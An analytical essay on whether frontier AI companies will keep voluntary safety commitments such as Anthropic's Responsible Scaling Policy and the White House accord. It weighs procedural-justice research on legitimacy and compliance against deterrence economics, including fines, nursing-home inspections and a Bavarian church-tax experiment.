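# Will AI developers keep safety rules because they accept them, or only because they are enforced?

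## The question, the rules AI developers now face, and the claim to be tested

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are others. Since 2023 these companies have taken on a growing number of safety rules, aimed mostly at preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or a developer losing control of its model. The companies wrote most of these rules themselves. They have also made public safety promises to governments, and a few legislatures have made parts of the rules law.

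Whether the voluntary part of this system will last depends on why companies follow rules. Managers and staff may think a rule is fair and its maker is entitled to make it, which social scientists call legitimacy. They may fear being caught and punished (deterrence), or they may follow the rule on condition that their rivals do too (contingent compliance). These motives look much the same from outside while the rule is easy to follow, but they lead to different behavior once it delays a product or gives a competitor the lead. A durable rule is one that the company still follows at that point and whose requirements have not changed.

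### Three layers of rules

One layer consists of safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. Each company writes its own framework and mostly assesses its own compliance. An outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its published reports. A company that breaches its framework damages its reputation and may lose staff, but no regulator can fine it for the breach as long as the framework stays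 voluntary.

AI developers have also made pledges to governments. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow their frameworks (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, the companies should set up controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it adds no legal requirement. No public authority receives reports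 under it or can impose sanctions (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). A company that broke it would presumably face embarrassment and lose some of the administration's goodwill.

The third layer is law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's Code of Practice, which spells out duties under its AI Act, places similar obligations on the companies that sign it. Legislators built these rules around existing frameworks, so much of the substance still comes from the companies. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complains that the American statutes also leave the checking to the companies. A violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million. By comparison, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026,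 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Frameworks and pledges are voluntary commitments, meaning safety promises that no law requires and no public authority can directly punish a company for breaking. The laws are mandated rules, even where nobody enforces them. The distinction can blur, because a law that requires a company to follow its own framework can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Anthropic keeps both a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for the statutes, and a more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) still presents on its website as "a voluntary framework".

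### If-then commitments

The core of these policies is the if-then commitment. As Karnofsky (2024) defines it, a developer promises to have certain protections in place once a model shows a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment if it needs more time to prepare them. (Holden Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewriting of its policy.) The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that the aim was to prepare for dangers that models at the time did not yet pose, without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

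With biological weapons, for example, the developer decides in advance what level of help would be unacceptable without extra protection, then tests each new model against that level. If a model reaches it, the developer must have stricter safeguards working before release. These are classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anthropic switched on safeguards of this kind, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025.

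Such a promise demands little of a company on the day it is made. Someone who doubts that models will ever be dangerous can sign it sincerely, because they expect the "if" never to come true. The burden comes later and all at once, when a finished model is waiting for release. So if no model has yet come near the threshold, we can learn rather little from years of good behaviour under an if-then commitment.

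Someone also has to decide whether the "if" condition has been met, which has proved hard. In announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. In doubtful cases, it put the safeguards in place anyway.

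A threshold on AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI itself improves, shows the same difficulty at a higher level of capability. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner is right that both statements can be true. But they leave a lot of room for judgement, and the company making the judgement also bears the consequences if the answer is yes. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the old policy, though Karnofsky does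 not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

### The case that voluntary commitments last

Anthropic has given the fullest account of why a company's own rules might hold. In its February 2026 announcement, it described how it had hoped in 2023 that its policy would work. Staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and would therefore build them faster. Other developers would feel pushed to publish similar policies, in a "race to the top", and over time the shared practice would become an industry standard or be written into law. Anthropic also expected that some of the later safeguards would be more than any single company could manage, and hoped that governments would have seen the danger by then.

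In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explained how this works in hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

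In its strongest form, the claim is that a developer that accepts a safety rule will keep it after it becomes expensive, even with no authority to compel it, because its own people regard the rule as a condition of doing business and because skilled workers and customers reward the company for keeping it. On this view, rivals copy the rule, which reduces the disadvantage of keeping it. By the time the rule becomes too expensive for any one company to bear, enough of the industry follows it for legislators to make it binding on the rest.

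Evidence supports parts of this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, some companies installed comparable filters against biological weapons, and lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels drew on the frameworks. Anthropic itself credited the policy with improving safeguards and encouraging other developers to adopt similar policies, but admitted that the thresholds had done little to create agreement about risk and that government action had been slow.

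Anthropic has also accepted delays to improve safety. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment work. Amodei calls that delay very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is indeed about half of a three-month lead. The company has also given outside evaluators employee-like access and plans an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it is also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

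These acts count against the view that competition makes restraint impossible, but they are weaker evidence that rules will last. By Amodei's account, the company chose the delay without an incident forcing it, and nothing in the reporting suggests that a written commitment required it. It is still unclear whether a company will follow a rule it wrote earlier when its managers would rather go ahead.

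People who defend voluntary commitments also disagree about what the commitments are for. Amodei wants them as a bridge to law. He signed the White House accord but told reporters it was only "a start", and he now asks Congress for binding legislation. Trump has said that AI firms should police themselves, and his adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". On that view, voluntary rules can stand in for law, at least for a good while. To serve as a bridge, the promises must survive a few years of growing pressure, but to replace law they must survive for as long as the danger lasts.

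### The case that only enforced rules bind

The opposing claim is that companies follow a rule only as far as somebody checks compliance and penalises breaches. This view doesn't require thinking badly of the people involved. Gallagher attributes the problem to the industry's structure, in which a company that slows down loses ground to those that do not, and the pressure grows with the money at stake. She cites an argument that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made in July 2024, well before the events that seem to support it. They argued that training runs cost billions of dollars, and that the investors and suppliers of computing power who provide those billions will not tolerate promises that reduce returns. Even a developer that began with safety as its motive therefore has to behave like a profit maximiser to stay at the frontier, and its policies "can and will easily be discarded once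 they become inconvenient".

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, raises a related objection to the White House accord, that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate, so running this race and the race for the lead together is not worthwhile. He also worries a little about the hiring mechanism, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practices they think it likes to hear about, and so give its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

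Enforcement could deter a company that wants to break the rule, or reassure one that wants to keep it but will not do so alone. Arguments on this side tend to conflate the two. Anthropic's stated reason for rewriting its policy in 2026 fits the second case, since it said some of the old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. Gallagher similarly writes that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. If developers lack reassurance, a fairly mild law that visibly binds everyone might help a great deal. If they need deterring, the odds of detection and the size of the penalty matter much more, and $1 million is not a large penalty.

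### Keeping a rule, breaking it and rewriting it

A small case from 2024 shows why it isn't enough to ask whether a company complied. Anthropic's policy then required it to evaluate its models every three months, and one round of tests finished three days late. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that it disclosed the lapse that October, explained that the extra days had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush. The company judged the risk minimal, and there is no particular reason to doubt that.

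Still, the late tests broke a rule that remained in place, so anyone could hold Anthropic to it, whereas the longer interval changed the rule itself. From then on, a test in the fifth month counted as full compliance. An observer who counted only breaches would have seen Anthropic's record improve, even though the new rule required tests only half as often. Durability therefore has to cover the content of a rule as well as obedience to it.

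Developers often have good reason to rewrite their safety rules. Nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026, and some revisions make the rules stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of its risk reports. A revision is suspicious when it weakens a requirement shortly before that requirement would have started to constrain the developer.

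The disputed case is Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund note that a footnote in the old policy had let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards, so the commitments were conditional in principle. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) makes the same defence and adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but grants that people could easily get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as abandoning earlier promises. A reader commenting online on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cited his 2024 definition, which included a promise to delay if needed, and found it odd to read into it an unstated exception for when nobody else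 delays.

Karnofsky has the stronger case on the letter of the policy, which was rewritten rather than broken. But a commitment has not lasted if its maker can revise it at will and does so when rivals will not match it, whether or not anyone broke it.

It is harder to spot a developer that will keep a rule only until it requires a sacrifice, because until then it behaves like a developer committed to the rule. Compliance should therefore count as stronger evidence the more sacrifice it required. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards count as evidence because they took serious work to build, but the company says it managed them "at reasonable costs". The higher levels of its old scale demanded far more. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, the strictest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

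### What each side predicts

The two claims lead to different forecasts depending on whether a developer accepts or resents a rule and whether anyone enforces it. "Accepted" means that the company's leaders think they ought to follow the rule. "Enforced" means that someone checks compliance and that a breach has consequences for the developer, so a law that no one polices counts as unenforced, as the pledges do.

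| | Enforced | Unenforced |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Durability claim: the company keeps the rule, even where inspectors cannot look. Enforcement claim: it keeps the rule as far as the checks reach, and acceptance adds little. | Durability claim: the company keeps the rule when it becomes costly, and does not water it down. Enforcement claim: it keeps the rule while that is cheap, then breaks or rewrites it. |
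| **Resented** | Durability claim: the company obeys the letter and looks for ways around the purpose. Enforcement claim: it keeps the rule if the likely penalty exceeds the gain from a breach. | Durability claim: the company drops the rule, unless staff or customers make that expensive. Enforcement claim: it drops the rule as soon as that pays. |

The two sides disagree most about rules that a developer accepts but nobody enforces. The frameworks and the White House accord belong in this group if the companies mean what they say. Both sides expect much the same result when a developer resents a rule that nobody enforces, so a broken promise of that kind is weak evidence for either side.

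In every cell, the forecast for one company can depend on what its rivals are doing, because a company may accept a rule and still refuse to be the only one keeping it. Acceptance is also hard to observe, even when the developer wrote the rule itself. The managers who have to pay for keeping the rule may not be the people who made the promise, and even the same people can come to resent one they wrote sincerely.

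## Whether companies obey rules because they think them fair

Acceptance is hard to observe inside a company, but psychologists have measured it in individuals for more than thirty years. Most of this work goes back to the psychologist Tom Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler argued that people who regard an authority as legitimate obey it because they think they ought to, whether or not they are likely to be punished. If he is right, and if companies behave like people in this respect, a developer that accepts a safety rule could keep it even when nobody enforces it.

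### From fair treatment to compliance

The theory starts with an encounter between a person and someone who has power over them, such as a police officer or a tax inspector. The person forms one opinion about the outcome, such as a fine, and another about how the official reached it. Tyler holds that the second opinion matters more. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, 2018) lists the six criteria by which Tyler thinks people judge a procedure. They ask whether they could tell their side of the story (voice), whether officials treat similar cases alike (consistency) and without bias (impartiality), and whether the decision rests on good information (accuracy). They also ask whether someone else can correct a mistake (correctability) and whether the official respects them (ethicality). *Mechanisms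 of Legal Effect* (2023), a methods guide for research on public health law, reduces these to voice, neutrality, trust and respect.

People who feel fairly treated come to see the authority as legitimate, and so feel a duty to obey it even when no official is around. For example, a driver whom the police treated decently at a roadside check should be a little more likely to keep to the speed limit on an empty road a month later. Governments value this sense of duty because they can't watch everybody.

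Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance. Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, combined the results of 64 studies covering 95 groups of people. To measure procedural justice, these studies typically asked people how far they agreed with statements about fairness, respect, neutrality and their chance to take part. For legitimacy, the statements concerned trust in the police or courts and the obligation to obey the law. The measures of compliance varied more, with some studies counting actual conduct, such as recent offences or arrests, and others asking what people intended to do or how they would act in an imaginary situation.

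Researchers count the felt duty to obey as part of legitimacy and don't measure it separately, so the claim that people feel bound by an authority they think legitimate is true largely by definition. The studies can only test whether fair treatment is associated with legitimacy and whether legitimacy is associated with obedience.

### How strong the links are, and whether they are causal

Walters and Bolger expressed each link as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

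| Link | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling fairly treated and seeing the authority as legitimate | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Seeing the authority as legitimate and complying | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Feeling fairly treated and complying | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The first link is fairly strong and the others are weak. A correlation of 0.14 means that beliefs about legitimacy account for about 2% of the differences in compliance between people. The figure of 0.23 is higher, but it comes from seven samples, and adjusting for studies that may have gone unpublished lowers it to 0.19.

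In Tyler's theory, fair treatment leads people to see an authority as legitimate, and legitimacy leads them to comply, so we should multiply the two links to get the effect of fair treatment on compliance. Walters and Bolger estimated the links together from studies that followed people over time and got 0.32 for the first and 0.22 for the second, which gives about 0.07. Someone who feels one standard deviation more fairly treated than average would then be about 0.07 standard deviations more compliant. With legitimacy held constant, fair treatment had no detectable effect of its own in these studies, as Tyler's theory predicts, so its total effect is small.

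Tax offenders may resemble a company that dislikes a rule more than the general public does. Kristina Murphy, Ben Bradford and Jonathan Jackson compared fairness with deterrence among tax offenders in Australia. The American Judges Association welcomed their study in *Procedural Fairness Works* (2015) as support for its own advice to judges. Walters and Bolger's correlations for the study's 359 offenders follow the general pattern. Feeling fairly treated by the tax office correlated at 0.57 with seeing the office as legitimate, but at only 0.11 with compliance.

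Even these modest correlations may not show that fairness causes anything. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raised this objection in an exchange with Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017). They accepted that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate tend to obey the law. But they found no good evidence that changing how the police treat people makes them more law-abiding. Tyler replied that experiments in social psychology and management make the theory plausible enough to act on. Both sides ended up agreeing that direct evidence from policing was scarce, and differed mainly over how to present this to policymakers.

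Causation could run the other way. In *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, Trinkner and colleagues (2019) describe the criticism that people who already respect the police may judge the same treatment more kindly, and that law-abiding people may think better of the police in general. Walters had earlier found some evidence for the first possibility in a study of young men with long records of delinquency. Their belief in legitimacy at 18 predicted how fairly they felt treated at 19, but their sense of fair treatment at 18 did not predict their belief in legitimacy a year later.

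In their follow-up article, *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), Nagin and Telep add that people's views of authority build up over a lifetime, from family, community and history, so one or two polite encounters are unlikely to shift them much. They also doubt that fair policing will reduce crimes such as robbery, because the laws against those crimes already have lasting legitimacy. This second argument is weaker for new technical regulations. Few people grow up with a view on how often a company should test an AI model, so how an authority introduces and applies such a rule may have more influence on whether people accept it.

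Newer research uses better methods but still mostly concerns the police. *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) notes that researchers around the world increasingly run experiments in which people read about an imaginary police encounter, then give their opinions. Such experiments can show that fair treatment changes attitudes, but not that it changes conduct, for which the evidence is weak.

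### Fairness in the regulation of businesses

None of the 95 groups in the meta-analysis consisted of companies. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) tested the theory on organisations, using Australian nursing homes. The federal government had taken over their inspection in 1987 and introduced 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. A team of at least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, rated every standard and discussed the ratings with the staff. The researchers measured compliance by the number of standards each home met. Independent inspectors who rated 50 homes a second time gave almost the same scores, so this measure is much more reliable than people's own reports of how law-abiding they are.

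Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly after 18 to 20 months. Makkai and Braithwaite then asked whether homes had improved more if their chief executives, called directors of nursing, thought the inspection process fair. They combined consistency, correctability, control, impartiality and ethicality into one ten-point scale of fairness, leaving out accuracy, which did not vary with the others. Among the 192 homes in the analysis, each extra point on the scale was associated with an extra 0.15 of a standard met, with a standard error of 0.20. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the estimate is imprecise enough that an improvement of half a standard per point would also fit the data, so the study doesn't rule out a useful effect.

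Only one of the separate aspects, control, predicted improvement. Control means that directors felt they had been able to put their point of view and that inspectors had taken notice, which is close to what Tyler calls voice. About half the directors thought that what they said had influenced the final ratings. Fear of penalties did not predict improvement, but homes improved more when their inspectors reported often praising homes for good work. Homes whose inspection team gave praise a good deal more often than average (by one standard deviation) improved by about one and a half standards more, out of 31.

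One weakness of the result for control is that the researchers asked directors about fairness only after the second inspection. A director whose home had just done well might have remembered the inspectors as better listeners than they were. Makkai and Braithwaite discuss a related possibility, that directors with more say persuaded inspectors to raise their ratings, and reply that independent inspectors agreed closely. This answers the concern about inflated ratings, but good ratings could still have affected how directors remembered the inspectors. The praise result is less open to this problem because the information about praise came from the inspectors rather than the directors.

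Fairness had a much clearer effect on whether directors liked the system. The fairness scale correlated at 0.54 with their satisfaction, while the home's own ratings hardly correlated with satisfaction. A company can evidently think well of its regulator without complying any better. When an AI developer welcomes a rule or praises how a government consulted it, we should be slow to infer that it will keep the rule.

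Braithwaite and Makkai's *Trust and Compliance* (1994), which studied the same homes, reports that compliance tended to improve where inspectors trusted a home's management, and that inspectors intervened more in homes they thought untrustworthy. Trust may have encouraged managers to try harder, or inspectors may have been good at spotting homes that were about to improve. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), by the same researchers, reports that homes improved most when inspectors openly disapproved of failures but treated managers with respect. Homes got worse under inspectors who stigmatised them, and results under tolerant, understanding inspectors fell in between. Respectful treatment therefore doesn't have to mean leniency. All three papers draw on one group of homes in one country, so they don't confirm each other as separate studies would.

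In a second case, Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that a sense of duty and concern for what others thought influenced Danish farmers' compliance as much as calculation did. This supports the durability claim better than the nursing-home study does, although it shows that duty matters and not that fair treatment produces it. Whether farmers knew the rules also mattered a great deal, but ignorance of the rules can hardly be an obstacle for a developer that wrote them. In an earlier study of the same kind of rules, *Håndhævelse og efterlevelse af regulering* ("Enforcement of and compliance with regulation"), May and Winter (1999) concluded that the choices made by enforcement agencies mattered more than the style of individual inspectors. One would expect the reverse if fair treatment by inspectors were the main influence on compliance.

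Rorie and colleagues tested the theory on American managers with environmental responsibilities. They described imaginary situations in which a manager ignored a regulator's order, mislabelled hazardous waste, released a toxic substance into a waterway or did more than the law required, and asked respondents how likely they were to do the same. Only 12% of the people they reached took part, a total of 717. Beliefs about fairness and legitimacy made little difference to their answers overall. Respondents who thought people should obey even a law they disagree with said they were less willing to ignore the regulator's order, but no less willing to release toxins or mislabel waste. The researchers conclude that fairness and legitimacy matter only when managers deal directly with regulators.

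The survey was a rather weak test of Tyler's chain. Its fairness questions were about how regulators should behave, such as whether they should let people defend themselves, and a manager could strongly agree that they should without ever having met a fair regulator. The finding about direct contact still makes sense, since it is hard for managers to feel fairly treated by an agency they have never dealt with.

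### A tax that nobody enforced

Surveys can't easily show whether people obey out of duty or fear, because most authorities punish at least some people. A local church tax in Bavaria allowed a more direct measurement. Members of the Protestant church owe the tax by law, at between €5 and €100 a year depending on income. Each May the church asks them to calculate and pay what they owe. It has the right to check the amounts against state tax records, but before 2012 it had never done so.

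Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, linked the church's payment records to official income records to find out what each of 35,603 people owed and had paid. They then randomly varied the church's letter. Among people who got the usual letter, 20.9% paid at least what they owed. Nine in ten of the rest paid nothing.

To test whether people paid because they overestimated the risk of getting caught, the researchers sent one group a letter saying that nobody would check. Payments hardly changed, so fear of an audit cannot explain why people paid. Many were being generous to their parish, since 44.5% of those who met the obligation gave more than they owed. The rest paid the exact amount, which suggests that they wanted to obey the law, because someone who wanted to help the parish or ease a bad conscience would have no particular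 reason to stop at the sum in the tax table. These exact payers, about 12% of everyone, are the best available evidence that people act on Tyler's felt duty even without enforcement.

In the published version of the study, Dwenger and colleagues (2016) call the amount of willing compliance substantial, and it is, since a purely self-interested person would have paid nothing. But the 79% who ignored the obligation once they knew that nobody checked matter more for judging whether voluntary rules will last, because the law required them to pay at most €100 a year.

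The payment records also show that both paying in full and underpaying were habits, and that underpaying was the more consistent one. In the group that got the usual letter, people who paid in full in 2011 had done so in an average of 2.1 of the previous three years, while people who underpaid in 2011 had underpaid in an average of 2.8.

Other letters tested the effect of adding enforcement or rewards. Letters that announced a possible audit led some evaders to pay and had no significant effect on people who already paid. Some letters offered a chance of public thanks in a newspaper or a cash prize. According to *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, these offers made evaders 16% less likely to increase their payments, while people who had given more than they owed tended to give still more. The researchers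 suggest that the rewards made a legal duty look optional. But when Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke (2016) told German Catholics that a church levy was legally a tax, people with weak motives gave less and people with strong motives did not react.

In both experiments, the people who paid less after a letter mentioned the law or the chance of an audit were weakly motivated to begin with, not strongly motivated. These results bear on the common worry that compelling people to do something will destroy their willingness to do it freely. If developers are similar, which nobody has tested, a company committed to a safety rule has little reason to become less committed when the rule becomes law.

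### Applying a theory of persons to AI companies

A theory about how individuals respond to an authority may not explain much about how an AI company behaves. A church member decides alone whether to pay, uses their own money and loses nothing to a neighbour who doesn't pay. At an AI company, a decision to delay a model involves researchers, managers, a board and investors, and the delay may let a rival take the lead.

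Makkai and Braithwaite anticipated part of this objection. They point to interviews from several industries in which managers who felt unfairly treated by regulators lost their commitment to complying. A company can also act on resentment in ways that an individual cannot, by shifting the harm to other people. The head of an American nursing-home association told them that a manager who resents a fine will take the money from food or medical supplies: "he'll spite the bureaucrats by cutting the meat and eggs expenditure".

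But nursing homes are small and the director of nursing runs them, whereas in a large AI company the person who feels bound by a safety framework may have little say over whether a model is released. Even in the nursing homes, 103 of the 341 changed director between the two inspections. If compliance depends on one person's sense of duty, it may end when that person leaves, unless the organisation has built the duty into its procedures.

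Rules that a company writes for itself present a further difficulty, because Tyler's chain begins with treatment by an authority, and here no outside authority exists. Control was the one aspect of fairness that went with better compliance in the nursing homes, but the directors of nursing had limited control. They could argue with inspectors about whether the home met a standard, but they couldn't delete the standard, and the inspectors made the final decision. An AI developer can rewrite the standard itself, as Anthropic did when it doubled the interval between its model evaluations. It is much less clear that this greater control improves compliance, as a defender of voluntary frameworks could argue, because having a say helps people accept a decision that someone else makes, and the company can make a different decision.

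Companies act through people, and most of those people did not write the rules. For an engineer or a safety tester, the authority is the company's management. Tyler, partly with Steven Blader, extended his theory to employees and found that their own ethical judgements influenced whether they followed company rules more than rewards and punishments did. Those judgements depended mainly on whether they felt fairly treated at work. Research on soldiers and law enforcement officers has produced similar results. This evidence suggests that a developer's staff will take its safety framework more seriously if managers listened to them when drawing it up and apply it as strictly to an important product as to a minor one. It should also help if someone other than the manager in charge of the launch can correct a bad decision.

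This reply defends much of the theory, but it supports the durability claim less than it seems to. Employees who regard management as legitimate will tend to follow the safety framework, but they will also tend to go along when management changes it. The survey by Rorie and colleagues randomly varied whether the manager in the story was acting on a supervisor's request, and respondents were more likely to consider breaking environmental rules when the supervisor had asked for it. The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, may hold a similar lesson. A review in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* argues that people in such situations do harm because they identify with their leaders' cause and believe they are acting virtuously. Employees who believe strongly in their company's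 mission may therefore be easier to persuade that the mission requires setting aside a safety rule.

So fair treatment inside a company probably protects a rule against careless or self-interested employees. It gives much less protection against leaders who decide that the rule has become too expensive, and this is the situation the two sides disagree about when they debate voluntary commitments. In Tyler's theory, people also obey rules that match their own morality, whatever they think of the authority behind them, and this motive could help. An employee who is convinced that a safeguard is necessary has a reason to resist when management drops it. But that conviction is about the rule's content, and it isn't obvious that fair procedures produce it.

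The theory applies more naturally to the new laws. These come from outside authorities, and developers had considerable influence on what they require. But the theory depends on personal encounters, and passing a law creates few of them. The nursing-home inspectors spent most of a day in each home and then went through the ratings with the staff. An AI company that mainly has to publish its framework and follow it could have hardly any contact with a regulator. If governments send inspectors to AI companies, the Australian results suggest the inspectors should listen, praise real improvements and say plainly when something is wrong.

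There are also only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an average is little help in predicting what any one of them will do, and a single company that doesn't feel bound could cause the catastrophe the rules are meant to prevent. A parish, by contrast, can use the money from the fifth of its members who pay, and a police force benefits from a small average fall in crime.

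## How inspections and penalties change what companies do

A company may follow a safety rule only because breaking it would cost too much. In the standard economic model of compliance, a plant exceeds its pollution limit when it gains more by doing so than it expects to lose in penalties. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) applies this model to paper mills.

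### The deterrence calculation

In symbols, a company that cares only about profit keeps a rule when

p × F + R > G

where p is the chance that it will have to pay a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, R is the loss it expects from a damaged reputation, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, split p into two parts, because somebody has to notice the breach and an authority then has to punish it. If inspectors notice half of all breaches and punish half of those, p is only a quarter.

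Anthropic reported revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. That is about $185 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53, $1 million, equals about eight minutes of revenue.

Suppose a safety rule would make a company of this size delay a model by two weeks, costing it about $26 million, or 1% of its revenue over those weeks. If the chance of a penalty is one half and we ignore reputation, the fine must exceed about $52 million to deter the company. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay, since a 13-hour delay would cost more. The EU's AI Act allows a fine of 3% of yearly revenue, which would be about $2 billion. The expected fine would then exceed the cost of the delay even if the company put its chance of paying at 2%.

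The example is simplified. Revenue is not profit, and a delay may postpone sales without losing them, so the gain from breaking the rule could be smaller. It could also be far larger if two weeks were enough for a rival to take the lead. If the gain were a tenth of a quarter's revenue, or $1.7 billion, even the $2 billion fine would deter only a company that thought it had more than an 80% chance of paying. The example also assumes that the company makes one decision, commits one violation, knows the odds of being fined and doesn't care about the rule for its own sake. The 1% is an assumption too, so the $52 million is not an estimate of the right fine. But $1 million would matter to a decision about when to release a model only if that assumption were very different, or if the breach also harmed the company in some other way.

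*Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties*, in Corporate Crime Reporter, describes a report on American nursing homes, which suggests that fines below half a percent of yearly patient revenue may be too small to deter. Nursing homes are much smaller businesses than Anthropic, so the comparison is rough, but half a percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would be about $340 million. The report also says that very large fines could damage a home's finances, and it does not settle what size is right.

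The formula also treats a company as one person, although the managers who break a rule rarely pay the company's fine themselves. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, argue that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties, including those aimed at the managers personally. They also criticise the common practice of reducing fines for companies that report their own violations or run compliance programmes, because the discount makes misconduct more profitable. In the example above, a 50% discount would raise the fine needed from $52 million to $104 million. The leading AI developers all have safety frameworks that they could present as compliance programmes, so discounted fines could easily become the norm.

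### Why companies comply more than small fines predict

Companies often follow rules even when breaking them appears to cost less. This is known as Harrington's paradox, after the economist Winston Harrington, who tried to explain it in 1988. *Regulatory Dealing*, a later paper on the paradox, uses the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as an example. The EPA rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the penalty a violator can expect if pursued is small compared with the cost of complying, yet companies comply a good part of the time.

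Shimshack and Ward's data on 217 large American pulp and paper mills show that compliance can be high even when the average penalty per violation is low. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills committed 423 violations of their limits on two common water pollutants. The authorities imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000, or about $2,700 per violation. That is surely much less than a mill could save by neglecting its treatment equipment. Even so, only a little over 2% of the mills were in violation in an average month.

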